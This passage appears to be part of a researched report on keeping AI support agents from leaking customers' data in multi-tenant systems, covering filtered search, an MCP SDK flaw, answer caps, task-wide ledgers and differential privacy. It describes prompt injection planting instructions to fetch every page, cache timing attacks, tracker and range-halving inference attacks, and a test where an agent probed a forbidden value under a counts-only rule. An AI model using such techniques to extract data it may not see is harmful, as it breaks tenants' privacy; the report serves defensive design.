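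Companies commonly let agents search old tickets and manuals. They typically split these documents into passages and store each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, regardless of which customer owns them. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested this with 300 documents from three made-up customers, or "tenants". When one tenant asked about another's subject, an unfiltered search returned the other tenant's passages in 98% to 100% of attempts. With a permission check, the search leaked no passages, even in 90 attempts at prompt injection. The check added about 19 milliseconds.

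It matters whether the filter runs before or after the search. Filtering first means searching only the bakery's passages. Filtering afterwards means finding the closest passages from all tenants and then discarding those that belong to others. Both protect the data, but the second can discard nearly everything. Arceo and Narsing measured the share of relevant passages among the first five results when the filter ran afterwards:

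| Passages in the index | Share of relevant passages found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

The software company would have the same problem. If 400 tenants shared an index equally and all had similar tickets about double charges, a search that fetched 25 passages would find one from the bakery only one time in 16 on average. The agent might then report that the bakery had never complained before. A search system that can filter by tenant before searching avoids this, as does a separate index for each tenant. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, notes that Amazon recommends either separate indexes or such filters.

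Caches, which store answers for reuse, can also leak one customer's data to another. If the bakery asks for its March total and the software saves the answer under "March total", tenant 119 may receive the bakery's figure when it asks the same question. Saving each answer under the tenant's number as well as the question prevents this.

Within one organisation, users may have different permissions, and a saved answer may not show what data went into it. Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, give the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to produce a list of high-value customers. The list contains no incomes, so an ordinary shared memory might give it to the marketing department, which has no permission to use income data. Sangaraju and Vissa record which database columns went into each answer. If S(a) is the set of sensitive columns behind answer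 a, and P(d) is the set of columns that department d may read, the memory returns the answer only when

S(a) ⊆ P(d).

In simulations with two database designs, shared memory without this check leaked 18.8% and 25.5% of the time. The check prevents these leaks by design if the records of the columns used are complete. But it reduced the share of requests that could reuse a saved answer from 95.8% to about 82%, so agents had to run more queries. The leak rates depend on the simulated mix of requests and don't estimate how often real companies leak data.

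The check depends on which columns the system records. When it recorded only half of them, one design still leaked 16.3% of the time and the other 10.3%. The leaks disappeared when it recorded 75% in the first design and 90% in the second. Automatic recording can miss columns hidden behind database views or stored procedures. The check also misses a risk score calculated from income if the record lists only the score, and it doesn't stop someone from combining several permitted answers.

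Model servers have caches too. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse its earlier work on that text and respond sooner. An attacker can submit guesses and watch for unusually fast responses, which suggest that someone else recently sent the same words. Cockroach Labs cites research from 2025 that demonstrated this attack against the model Llama2-13B. Companies that run their own models can prevent it by keeping a separate cache for each tenant.

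Agents may also keep notes between sessions. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that shared notes can leak between users even when nobody attacks the system. *GateMem* (2026) used 91 long scenarios and 2,218 checks to test agents whose memory is shared by people with different permissions. It found a persistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting permissions and forgetting deleted information, and concluded that current agents are far from reliable in this setting. The support agent's notes belong in a table with a tenant number and a row-level policy, like any other customer data.

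A full log of the agent's tool calls contains the rows they returned, so an engineer or another agent with access to the log may be able to read every customer's data. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) lists shared logging and stolen search-database credentials as leak routes that its tests of prompts did not cover. The software company could log record IDs instead of contents and still establish which records an agent had read.

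Testing each of these places separately can miss a leak that passes through several. An agent might read a value from the database, save it in its notes and later send it to another agent. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found no benchmark that follows data through a whole chain like this under a stated privacy policy.

### The MCP fault that mixed up connections

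A server can send data to the wrong customer even when the database returns the right rows. This could happen with the official TypeScript kit for building MCP servers. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the security advisory for CVE-2026-25536, describes two faults in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high.

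The first fault concerns the transport, the part of the server that records which connection each request came from. Clients number their requests, and the kit's standard client counts up from 0, so two customers can easily send requests with the same number at the same time. If they share a transport, the second request overwrites the first one's record. The answer to the bakery's request number 3 could then go to tenant 119. This fault affects every kind of request, including ordinary tool calls.

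The second fault concerns the server object, the part of the program that runs the tools. It keeps a reference to one transport, and connecting a second client silently replaces that reference. Several kinds of message can then go to the wrong client:

- Progress updates can go astray while a tool is running. So can requests for the client's model to generate text or for its user to supply information. A silent leak requires matching message numbers; otherwise the kit reports an error.
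- Messages that the server sends outside any request go to whichever client connected last, even if no numbers match.
- Final answers may also go astray, but the advisory is inconsistent about this. It first states that they reach the right client, then explains that they can go to the wrong one if the request arrives after a second client has connected.

Both faults require at least two clients at the same time. Whether a server was exposed depended on what it reused.

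| Server setup | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|
| New server object and transport for each request | No | No |
| New server object and transport for each session | No | No |
| Separate transport for each session, shared server object | No | Yes |
| New transport for each request, shared server object | No | Yes |
| Both shared across requests, with no sessions | Yes | Yes |

The two middle setups have a "Yes" only under the second fault. The advisory treats them as safe if the tools return results and send no other messages. Because the advisory is inconsistent about final answers, developers would do better not to rely on that exception.

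Version 1.26.0 reports an error when a program reuses these parts unsafely. Developers who couldn't upgrade could create a new server object and transport for each request or session. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that another package, mcp-handler, accepted the faulty versions until its own version 1.1.0, so some developers may have been using the kit without knowing it.

A company can look for such faults by running many sessions at once for test tenants, each with distinctive fake records, and checking that no record appears in the wrong session. The sessions need to overlap because these faults don't appear when customers are tested one at a time.

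### Work that needs many customers' data

Isolation also blocks some legitimate work that needs data from more than one tenant. A thief might use a stolen card once at each of 30 tenants, and each payment could look normal to an agent that sees only one tenant's data. The bakery may want to know whether its customers pay later than those of similar businesses. The software company's own finance team needs totals for all 400 tenants.

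Filtered totals can also be wrong without any warning. More than three quarters of the rows in one large table in the hotel system had no tenant number, so the filter hid them from everyone. This protected the data, but an agent adding up the table would have missed most of the rows.

The company can prepare aggregates in advance for comparisons between businesses. A scheduled program could calculate the typical payment delay for each industry every month and save only the results in a table that all tenants may read. The support agent could then quote the figure without access to the underlying records. Because the agent couldn't choose which tenants to include, it couldn't subtract one total from another to work out tenant 119's payments, as in the earlier example. The company would still need to set a minimum group size and round the results, since a month-to-month change could reveal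 the figures of a tenant that had just joined.

Agents can share what they learn in a similar way. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that separates reusable experience from individual users' preferences. The support agent might share the steps for resolving a double charge but not the bakery's name or invoices. The proposal calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. A person should probably also review each lesson before other tenants' agents can read it.

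Fraud detection needs individual records rather than aggregates. The company could approve a separate agent for this, with its own login that can read payment amounts and coded card numbers from all tenants, but no names or messages. The agent would be much harder to attack through prompt injection because it wouldn't read customers' free text. It could send suspicious cases to a member of staff and have no way to reply to customers. As with the billing agent earlier, the support agent must not be able to get other tenants' data by asking the fraud agent.

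## What does a cap on each answer stop, and what does it miss?

A per-answer cap limits how much data one query or tool call may return. It is most useful against a single bad request. If the support agent runs on a service account and leaves the tenant filter out of a query, the database could return all 250,000 records, but a 50-row cap would limit the result to 50. The agent can still send more queries, and a cap can also hide records that the agent needs for a correct answer.

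### Forms of cap, and where to enforce them

A company can cap an answer in several ways:

- A row limit returns at most, say, 50 rows, however many match.
- A page size also returns 50 rows, but adds a marker that the agent can use to fetch the next 50.
- A response-size limit cuts the text of the result after a set number of characters.
- A column limit leaves out fields that the task doesn't need, such as bank details.
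- Exact lookup returns a record only if the request contains its identifier, such as an invoice number. This stops the agent from browsing, provided the identifiers are hard to guess. An agent that has seen invoice 5012 can easily try 5013.

A cap is easiest to add in the tool. A gateway, a program that all the agents' queries pass through, can apply one cap to every tool. A cap in the database is the hardest to bypass, but PostgreSQL has no setting for the maximum number of rows a login may fetch. The company could instead write a database function that searches the invoices and returns at most 50, then let the agent's login run only that function. A view (a saved query that acts like a table) with a built-in limit would work badly because the database would pick 50 rows before applying the agent's search.

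Models often add a row limit to the queries they write. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes this as a common precaution against huge results. It recommends accepting limits of 1,000 rows or more, and checking smaller ones that the user didn't ask for, since they may change the answer. These limits don't provide any security, because the model can leave them out of its next query.

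Some systems cap the data twice. The database agent in *SQL Query Engine* (2026) returns up to 50 rows to the user's software, but by default shows the model only 3 when it checks its own work. In *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026), the database could return up to 10,000 rows, and the software cut the text to 4,000 or 8,000 characters before the model read it.

### What should a cap count?

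In *FactGate*, Wu (2026) criticizes three common measures. Counting queries ignores the size of the answers, counting rows understates how much data goes into an average over millions of records, and counting bytes gives a result that depends on how the software encodes the data.

Suppose each of the bakery's 625 records describes one customer in 20 fields and 400 characters. The table compares four possible answers.

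| Answer | Rows | Cells | Distinct customers | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 full records | 20 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Names and email addresses of all the bakery's customers | 625 | 1,250 | 625 | 25,000 |
| One customer's 300 support messages | 300 | 1,200 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Average balance across all tenants | 1 | 1 | 250,000, or none | 6 |

A cap of 50 rows would cut the second and third answers but allow the fourth. The average counts as 250,000 customers if the cap includes the records used to compute an answer, and as none if it doesn't. Few systems count those records, though Wu's counts them over a whole task.

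A cap on characters doesn't reliably limit how many customers an answer exposes. A limit of 20,000 characters allows 50 full records, or 500 pairs of names and email addresses. Leaving out columns therefore lets one answer expose ten times as many customers, even though it usually protects data. For the support agent, the best unit is probably distinct customers, since a ticket rarely concerns many of them. That cap also needs a limit on columns, because it counts a customer once whether the answer reveals a postcode or a full message history.

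Agent software often limits the number of characters in a tool's result anyway, mainly to save money and space in the model's context. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines seven frameworks for building agents. Langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of a result, smolagents deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters, and three frameworks don't cut results at all. The coding agent SWE-agent allows 100,000 characters by default (*TurnCost*, 2026), enough for the bakery's entire contact list.

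Glean's commercial product for workplace agents sets a hard cap on tool calls in each run and a maximum size for each tool's response, but its documentation, *Agent execution limits*, gives no figure for either. The product also stops scheduled runs after about 30 minutes. Glean says it set these limits for cost, speed and output quality, so a customer shouldn't assume they are tight enough to protect data.

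### Fifty rows, two hundred calls

If an agent can reach R records, receives at most c records per answer and can make n calls, it can obtain as many as

min(R, c × n).

The support agent can make 200 calls in a session. Without isolation, a cap of 50 rows allows it 10,000 records, as many as 16 tenants have between them, and 25 such sessions could copy the whole database. With isolation it can still copy all 625 of the bakery's records. Lowering the cap helps less than one might expect:

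| Cap per answer | Records per session without isolation | Records per session with isolation | Calls needed to copy the bakery's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 625 | 13 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 625 | 32 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 625 | 125 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 209, more than a session allows |

The cap would have to be as low as 3 to protect any of the bakery's records from a single session, and a ticket that needed 20 records would then take at least seven calls. These figures assume each call returns new records. An agent can get new records each time by asking for the next page, or by searching for customers whose names begin with A, then B, and so on.

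A company can also limit how quickly a user can collect rows. Arcjet's *How to Stop AI Agents Accessing Data They Should Not*, a security vendor's guide, includes sample code that gives each user an allowance of 60 rows and adds 20 a minute. At that rate, copying the bakery's records would take about 29 minutes, and copying 10,000 records would take more than eight hours. The code deducts the number of rows a call requests, so the tool must also ensure the query returns no more than that.

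### Two permitted totals can reveal one person

A row limit does little to restrict totals, as the earlier example of tenant 119's payments showed. Databases that publish statistics often use a minimum group size instead, refusing any total computed from too few records. A minimum group size of 10 would block a query for one customer's total debt, which a cap of 50 rows allows, but it would allow a list of 200 customers, which the cap blocks.

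Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a minimum group size doesn't keep individual values secret. In their example, a database covers 12 people at a fictional university college and refuses to give totals for fewer than 2 people. It must also refuse totals for more than 10, because otherwise someone could subtract the total salary of everyone except a professor called Dodd ($179,000) from the total for all 12 people ($194,000) and get Dodd's salary, $15,000.

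Even with both rules in place, an attacker who knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science can work out Dodd's salary from two permitted queries:

1. The five women earn $90,000 in total.
2. The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total.

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The attacker can confirm that the groups differ by one person by asking for their sizes.

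This version needs a suitable pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, a single group T that works for any target. If S(G) is the total for group G, then for a target C,

S(C) = S(C or T) + S(C or not T) − S(T) − S(not T).

Together, the first two totals count the target twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the last two removes everyone once, which leaves the target's value. If T is the men in the college, Dodd's salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $104,000 − $90,000, which is again $15,000.

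With n records and a minimum group size of k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k records can serve as T. If the bakery's 625 records had a minimum group size of 20, any group of 40 to 585 customers would work, such as everyone who joined before a certain date. Raising the minimum to 100 would still let an attacker use any group of 200 to 425. It would also block totals for a single branch with 25 records, so legitimate users would lose more than the attacker.

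Each query in the attack is acceptable by itself, so a rule that checks queries one at a time can't detect the attack. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, discuss adding small random errors, or noise, to the data. That can work for surveys, but a support agent has to tell the bakery exactly what it owes.

### When part of the data looks like all of it

Caps can also cause wrong answers. Suppose the bakery's employee asks how many invoices are overdue. There are 140, the tool returns 50, and the agent answers "50". If the employee asks about an invoice that was not among those 50, the agent may say it doesn't exist.

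In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) measured both kinds of error using a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. One search tool returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. Another searched only the first million characters of a text but reported a full search. Jeffries gave three models the same results in two wordings, the misleading one and one that stated the limits and gave instructions for handling them.

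| Error | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the number of documents shown as the archive's total | 62% | 0% |
| Saying that a word is absent when it is in the unsearched part | 100% | 8% |

Other models asked to check the answers accepted false ones in all 60 tests of these two errors when given the misleading wording, but rejected them all when given the clear wording. These rates don't measure how often agents make the mistakes in practice, because Jeffries chose cases known to cause trouble and didn't let the agents search again.

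Stronger models make such mistakes less often. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 98%. Many of the search tools returned at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. Even so, leading models occasionally found five calendar events and assumed there were no more. The cap also made one type of task impossible, because the agent couldn't find out who had the fewest tasks by looking at five at a time. Styles and Miller raised the cap on that tool to 200.

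An agent may also change the wrong account. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. Their simulated shop had two customers with the same name and postcode, and its search returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 agents altered that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in about a fifth. The test relies on a coincidence that may be rare, and only 4 of the 418 lookup tools in the study clearly returned just the first of several possible matches.

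Tools that hide a cap are much more common. Zhao and colleagues found that 40% of the capped tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits gave no sign that more records existed. In most of these, the underlying system provided a sign but the tool dropped it. Agents don't reliably make up for the missing sign. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes an audit of 15 scientific tools in which the agent generally reported outright errors but often failed to mention that results might be incomplete.

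Limits on characters can also cut a record in half. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults, where a character limit cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results and left every one of those as invalid JSON, the structured text format the tools used. One list near the end of the results reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while an earlier list reached it in 99.3%. In a controlled test, the agent still found the right answers but made up to 43% more tool calls, so a badly designed cap may lead an agent to request more data.

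### Telling the agent what is missing

The simplest remedy is for the tool to report how many records matched and how many it returned. One PostgreSQL query can supply both:

```sql
SELECT invoice_no, amount, count(*) OVER () AS total_matches
FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'overdue'
ORDER BY invoice_no
LIMIT 50;
```

The database counts the matches before it applies the limit, so every returned row includes the total, 140. With row-level security, the count covers only the bakery's invoices. If the exact number is sensitive, the tool can fetch 51 rows, return 50 and report only that there are more. The tool has to put this notice in the text of its result, because MCP has no standard field for marking a result as partial.

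The notice should also suggest what to do next. *TurnCost* examined 518 results that had been cut short in the records of coding agents. After a notice with advice, such as a way to narrow the search, the agents narrowed their search in the next step 76.9% of the time. After a notice without advice, they did so 44.0% of the time, though there were only 50 such cases.

Letting the agent request more pages may work less well. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found no request for a second page in the logs of one MCP product, although this did not hold in two other sets of logs. But an attacker can plant an instruction that tells the agent to fetch every page. So paging could fail to help in ordinary use while still allowing a theft.

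The database should calculate totals itself. A tool that counts overdue invoices can return 140 without showing the agent any of them. In *REGAL* (2026), a design for company monitoring data, the agent chooses from a fixed set of such measures and can't write its own queries. A fixed set also makes the tracker attack harder, as do the industry figures prepared in advance, but someone has to anticipate each question.

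A narrower search can avoid both confusion and exposure. When Zhao and colleagues made the shop's search list both customers, agents altered the wrong account less often, but they revealed the other customer's data in 30% of conversations, even though the user could give a street address. The researchers then made the tool ask for the street and withhold both records until one matched. This prevented wrong changes and leaks, which the design guarantees if the user is truthful. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The check doesn't replace a login, since a stranger may also know the address.

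Sometimes the user needs a long list. If the bakery's employee asks for all 625 records, the tool can save them to a file, give the employee a link and tell the agent only that the file has 625 rows. Glean provides download links for some oversized results. But the agent must not be able to open the file, and the link should work only for the employee's login. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent can search and read the saved file. This saves space in the agent's context but doesn't limit the data it can access.

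Keeping the data from the model also protects against instructions planted in the records. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a database agent that writes code to process the data but never reads the results. The agent therefore can't judge whether the results answer the question. If it queried the wrong year, the bakery's employee would have to notice the mistake.

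## Can a limit hold across a whole task?

A running total limits how much data a task may obtain over all its queries. Suppose the software company allows 200 distinct records per ticket, ten times what the largest typical ticket needs. Without isolation, a cap of 50 rows allowed 10,000 records per session, enough to copy the whole database in 25 tickets. The running total raises that to 1,250 tickets. With isolation as well, one ticket exposes at most 200 of the bakery's 625 records.

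A cap on total records works only if the agent can't reset the count. It also doesn't limit what someone can learn from each record, since a few yes-or-no questions about a single record can reveal a value that the agent never displays.

### Building the total

The company should keep the total for each ticket, using a ticket number that the ticketing system assigns and the model can't change. If it kept the total for each session instead, an agent that crashed and reconnected would start again from zero.

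Agents repeat requests often enough for this to matter. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem for actions such as payments. For example, a user approves one $500 transfer, and the agent receives an access token that works once. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again, receives a new token and pays twice. In 10,152 runs where the outcome of the first call was uncertain, agents proposed an equivalent call 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 24% after a hand-over or restart.

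Keeping a list of used tokens prevented none of these repeats, because each new request got a new token. A permanent record tied to the user's approval prevented them all, provided the payment system could recognise a repeated request. It worked equally well whether the token carried the details or a server kept them.

For the support agent, the permanent record is a ledger: a stored list of what each ticket has already obtained. It could be a PostgreSQL table with one row for each pair of ticket and record, and a rule against duplicate pairs. Suppose a search for ticket 7041 finds records 88, 89 and 90. Before giving them to the agent, the tool runs:

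```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM tickets WHERE ticket_no = 7041 FOR UPDATE;
INSERT INTO records_read (ticket_no, record_id)
  VALUES (7041, 88), (7041, 89), (7041, 90)
  ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
SELECT count(*) FROM records_read WHERE ticket_no = 7041;
COMMIT;  -- or ROLLBACK if the count is over 200
```

The second line locks the ticket's row, so another query for the same ticket must wait. Without the lock, two queries could each find 190 records in the ledger, each add 10 and together take the ticket to 210. The `INSERT` skips records that are already in the ledger, so fetching a record again doesn't count toward the limit. If the count exceeds 200, the tool cancels the transaction and withholds the records. The agent's own database login must not have permission to change either table.

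For actions, it is safest to deduct from the task's quota before the tool runs. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents' permissions, does this, so a failed attempt still uses some of the quota. *AGATE* (2026), a design for defending agents while they run, also deducts from an approval's limits before the call, and refuses the call if it can't determine the amount. For a search, the number of matching records is usually unknown until the database has run the query. The tool can deduct the most records the query could return, as Arcjet's sample code does. It is more accurate to run the query, then update the ledger before releasing the result.

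Quotas can also break a task when an early call uses up what a later one needs. Suppose a task may delete items A and B once each, and the software uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the permission for B to cover A as well, deleting A may use that permission and leave none for B. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes. In a test of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that kept every workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Their proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time, so they don't cover the two simultaneous queries above.

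### Distinct records or rows?

If the company counted rows, an agent that read the same 20 records ten times would reach a limit of 200, even though it had received only 20 distinct records.

Wu compared the two ways of counting by running the same 100 queries under different limits. The queries often repeated and drew on 18 base facts (rows and fields in the database). One limit was 175 rows and another was 70 queries, each 70% of what the whole sequence used. Wu ran the queries in three orders, and both limits let all 18 facts through every time. FactGate, Wu's system for counting distinct facts, had a limit of 12 base facts and never released more.

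In a simulated replay where every limit refused queries in the same way, the row and query limits also blocked 9 to 29 queries that would have revealed nothing beyond what the agent obtained anyway. FactGate blocked no such queries, but it was stricter overall, allowing 36 to 46 of the 100 queries, compared with 55 to 75 under the row limit.

It is harder to decide how much a total or an average should count toward the limit. Counting all 140 records used to work out how many overdue invoices the bakery has would use most of the ticket's allowance, but if totals didn't count at all, the agent could request as many as it likes.

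### FactGate's three budgets

FactGate deals with this by giving each task three separate budgets, all of which count distinct facts:

- Values returned are the individual values in the answers, such as the amount on an invoice.
- Base facts used are the rows and fields behind the answers, including fields the agent never sees. An average of 625 balances returns one value but uses all 625 balances.
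- Query outcomes are the conditions that queries test, plus each distinct query together with its result. An empty result counts too, since it is informative to learn that no customer owes more than $5,000.

Which budget matters most depends on the work. The first budget restricts an agent that lists records, and the second restricts one that computes totals. But to allow even one total over a whole dataset, the second budget has to be as large as that dataset, and then it no longer restricts other queries on the same data. The third budget is then the main limit on the agent.

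FactGate handles each query in five steps:

1. It checks that the approved task permits the query.
2. It runs the query on a fixed copy of the data and stores the result in encrypted form, out of the agent's reach.
3. It works out which facts the query needs and compares them with the ledger.
4. In one transaction, it charges for the new facts if all three totals stay within their budgets. Otherwise it refuses the query and charges nothing to these budgets.
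5. Only after charging does it make the result available.

For each kind of fact, let K be the set already in the ledger, F(q) the set that query q needs, and B the budget. FactGate allows the query only if

|K ∪ F(q)| ≤ B

holds for all three kinds. Because this is a union of sets, a fact that is already in the ledger adds nothing.

FactGate processes simultaneous queries without making them wait for a lock. If another query changes the ledger first, FactGate compares the sets again, up to sixteen times. When 50 queries arrived at once for a single task, 76 of 600 failed because they ran out of attempts, and these didn't count toward the task's limit. In a follow-up test, all 600 succeeded when the client could resubmit a failed query up to three times.

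A task and its subtasks share one ledger, so an agent can't get a new budget by handing work to another agent. A subtask may have lower limits than its parent but never higher ones. A person has to approve every task and subtask.

### A worked example with five rows

Wu illustrates the charges with a five-row table whose columns are ID, department and amount. The first query requests the ID and amount of every row in department S, and three rows match.

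- The query returns 3 × 2 = 6 values.
- It uses 3 × 4 = 12 base facts: for each matching row, the row itself, its department, its ID and its amount.
- It has 2 outcomes: the condition "department is S", and the query together with its result.

The table shows what FactGate charges for this query and for several that follow it.

| Query | Values | Base facts | Outcomes | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
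| IDs and amounts in department S | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 2 |
| The IDs alone, then the amounts alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 4 |
| A page with two of the three rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 / 12 / 5 |
| The first query, limited to amounts over 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| An exact repeat of the first query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| The same columns for department T | Refused | Refused | Refused | 6 / 12 / 7 |

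Splitting the first query or requesting it page by page doesn't change how much data counts against the budget. The condition on amounts adds no base facts because the ledger already contains those amounts. With budgets of 6, 12 and 7, the task has nothing left for department T, but it and its subtasks can still repeat its earlier queries.

### Coverage and speed

FactGate can count facts only for the kinds of query it has rules for. To test how many queries it would reject, Wu froze the rules, wrote 40 new reporting questions and had Claude write a database query for each one. Claude saw a description of the data but not FactGate's restrictions. FactGate accepted 22 of the 40 queries (55%) without edits. It accepted 28 of 40 (70%) in an earlier set, but Wu had extended the rules after seeing that set, so 55% is the better guide. It accepted none of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark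 for complex business analysis.

Of the 18 rejected queries, 11 used features that Wu could add support for under the existing counting rules, such as dates written in a particular format. Six needed new counting rules, for example to compare two columns, and one contained stray text. Wu did not let Claude rewrite the rejected queries and did not check whether the accepted ones answered the questions. The 55% is therefore the share of first attempts written in a form FactGate could handle.

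FactGate is also slow, taking 21.8 to 144 times as long as a direct query. These are median times for some of the queries:

| Query | Direct | Through FactGate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows, 16 columns | 0.9 ms | 130 ms | 144 |
| 5,000 rows, 2 columns | 2.9 ms | 101 ms | 34.5 |
| Three rows of totals, from 1.2 million base facts | 30 ms | 2,459 ms | 80.8 |
| 100,000 rows, 16 columns | 174 ms | 3,797 ms | 21.8 |

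The query with the highest ratio is small and still finishes in about an eighth of a second, which a person waiting for an agent's reply would hardly notice. The delays of several seconds come from large results and from totals over a lot of data, where FactGate has to identify every fact involved.

For the support agent, the fixed copy of the data is a bigger obstacle than speed, because customers often write about something that happened the same day, which the copy may not include. A person must also approve each task, which is more practical for a monthly report than for a queue of tickets. The simple ledger of record numbers works on live data and is probably enough for most tickets. FactGate's three budgets suit an agent that writes reports better.

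### Finding a hidden value by halving the range

Suppose an employee of the bakery is allowed to count customers but not to see what each one owes. The employee wants to find the debt of one customer, Rossi, and knows it is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. They ask how many customers named Rossi owe at least $512. If the answer is 1, they next ask about $768, and if it is 0, they ask about $256. There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible amounts at the start and each answer halves the number left, so ten questions find the exact debt.

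The limit of 200 distinct records doesn't prevent this, because all ten questions concern the same record. A minimum group size would block these questions, but the tracker attack can get around it.

FactGate's third budget does limit such questions, because each new threshold uses two outcomes. Wu tested this with a hidden value of 1,910, which the attacker knew was between 0 and 2,047.

| Budget for outcomes | Questions allowed | What the attacker learned |
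|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | The value is from 1,792 to 1,919 |
| 12 | 6 | The value is from 1,888 to 1,919 |
| 24 | 11, all that were needed | The value is 1,910 |

FactGate's default budget of 128 outcomes allows 64 such questions, enough to find any whole number that fits in 64 bits. The default therefore gives little protection to a single hidden value.

Wu also tested how an AI agent behaves under these limits in 36 runs on a table of ten expense receipts. In half the runs, row-level security confined the agent to one department, but nothing limited its total. In the other half, the agent used FactGate with budgets of 10 values, 18 base facts and 12 outcomes. The agent's instructions didn't mention the budgets.

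Each half had nine runs of an ordinary task and nine of a probing task. The ordinary task was to list the department's receipts of at least 1,000 and count all its receipts. The probing task was to find the largest receipt as precisely as possible, under a stated rule that permitted only counts.

| Result | Row-level security alone | FactGate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task: correct answers | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
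| Ordinary task: median number of steps | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary task: median number of distinct values obtained | 14 | 6 |
| Probing task: runs with a refused query | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Probing task: median width of the final range | 0.4 | 625 |

In the ordinary task, the agent first tried to list every receipt in the department. FactGate blocked the request, so the agent limited it to receipts of at least 1,000 and finished the task without seeing the smaller ones. In the probing task, row-level security let the agent keep halving the range until it had practically found the amount. FactGate allowed six counts in each run and blocked all 17 further attempts. Two of the nine runs ended with much wider ranges, of 6,250 and 10,000, because the agent started with very high guesses.

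This is encouraging for a running total, since it didn't reduce the number of correct answers on the ordinary task. But it is a small test with one agent, and the budgets were close to what the ordinary task needed. In a separate simulation, Wu varied the budgets for 23 permitted reporting queries and for the attack on the hidden value. At the standard setting, 21 of the 23 queries fitted within the budgets, and the attacker completed 6 of the 11 halvings. Doubling the budgets made room for all 23 queries but also let the attacker find the exact value. None of the eight settings allowed every permitted query while keeping the value hidden. The simulation used only one set of queries and one hidden value, so it can't show how common this conflict is.

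### Refusals carry information

A refusal can reveal data too. Suppose an employee learns that the highest debt among customers A, B and C is $900, then asks for the highest debt among A and B. An answer below $900 would show that C owes $900. If the system refuses only in that case, the employee can infer from the refusal that C owes $900.

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) addresses this with simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. Anyone who knows these could predict the decision, so the decision reveals nothing more. However, the system has to refuse the second question every time, even when the answer would be harmless.

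FactGate and the ticket ledger instead check a query's result before allowing or refusing it. If a ticket has used 195 of its 200 records, a refused search shows that at least six new records match. An attacker can vary the search and learn a little from each refusal. FactGate limits this with a fourth budget, which caps requests at 128 by default and counts refused queries too. But each subtask has its own request budget, so the number of possible refusals grows with the number of approved subtasks.

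The time a refusal takes might also reveal something, since FactGate runs the query before deciding whether to refuse it. Wu's measurements neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits inference directly. The system adds random noise to each answer, so that nobody can tell with confidence whether any one person's data went into it. Formally, a method M for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible answers,

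Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The values of ε add up across questions, so the total for ten questions at ε = 0.1 is at most 1. A company can cap this total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it is used up.

For a count of customers, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. Suppose 90 of the bakery's 625 customers are behind on their payments. At ε = 0.1, the answer would typically be off by about 10, which is good enough for a rough picture. The questions about Rossi would become almost useless, because the true answer is 0 or 1 and the noise would still typically be about 10. Repeating a question to average out the noise would use up the budget.

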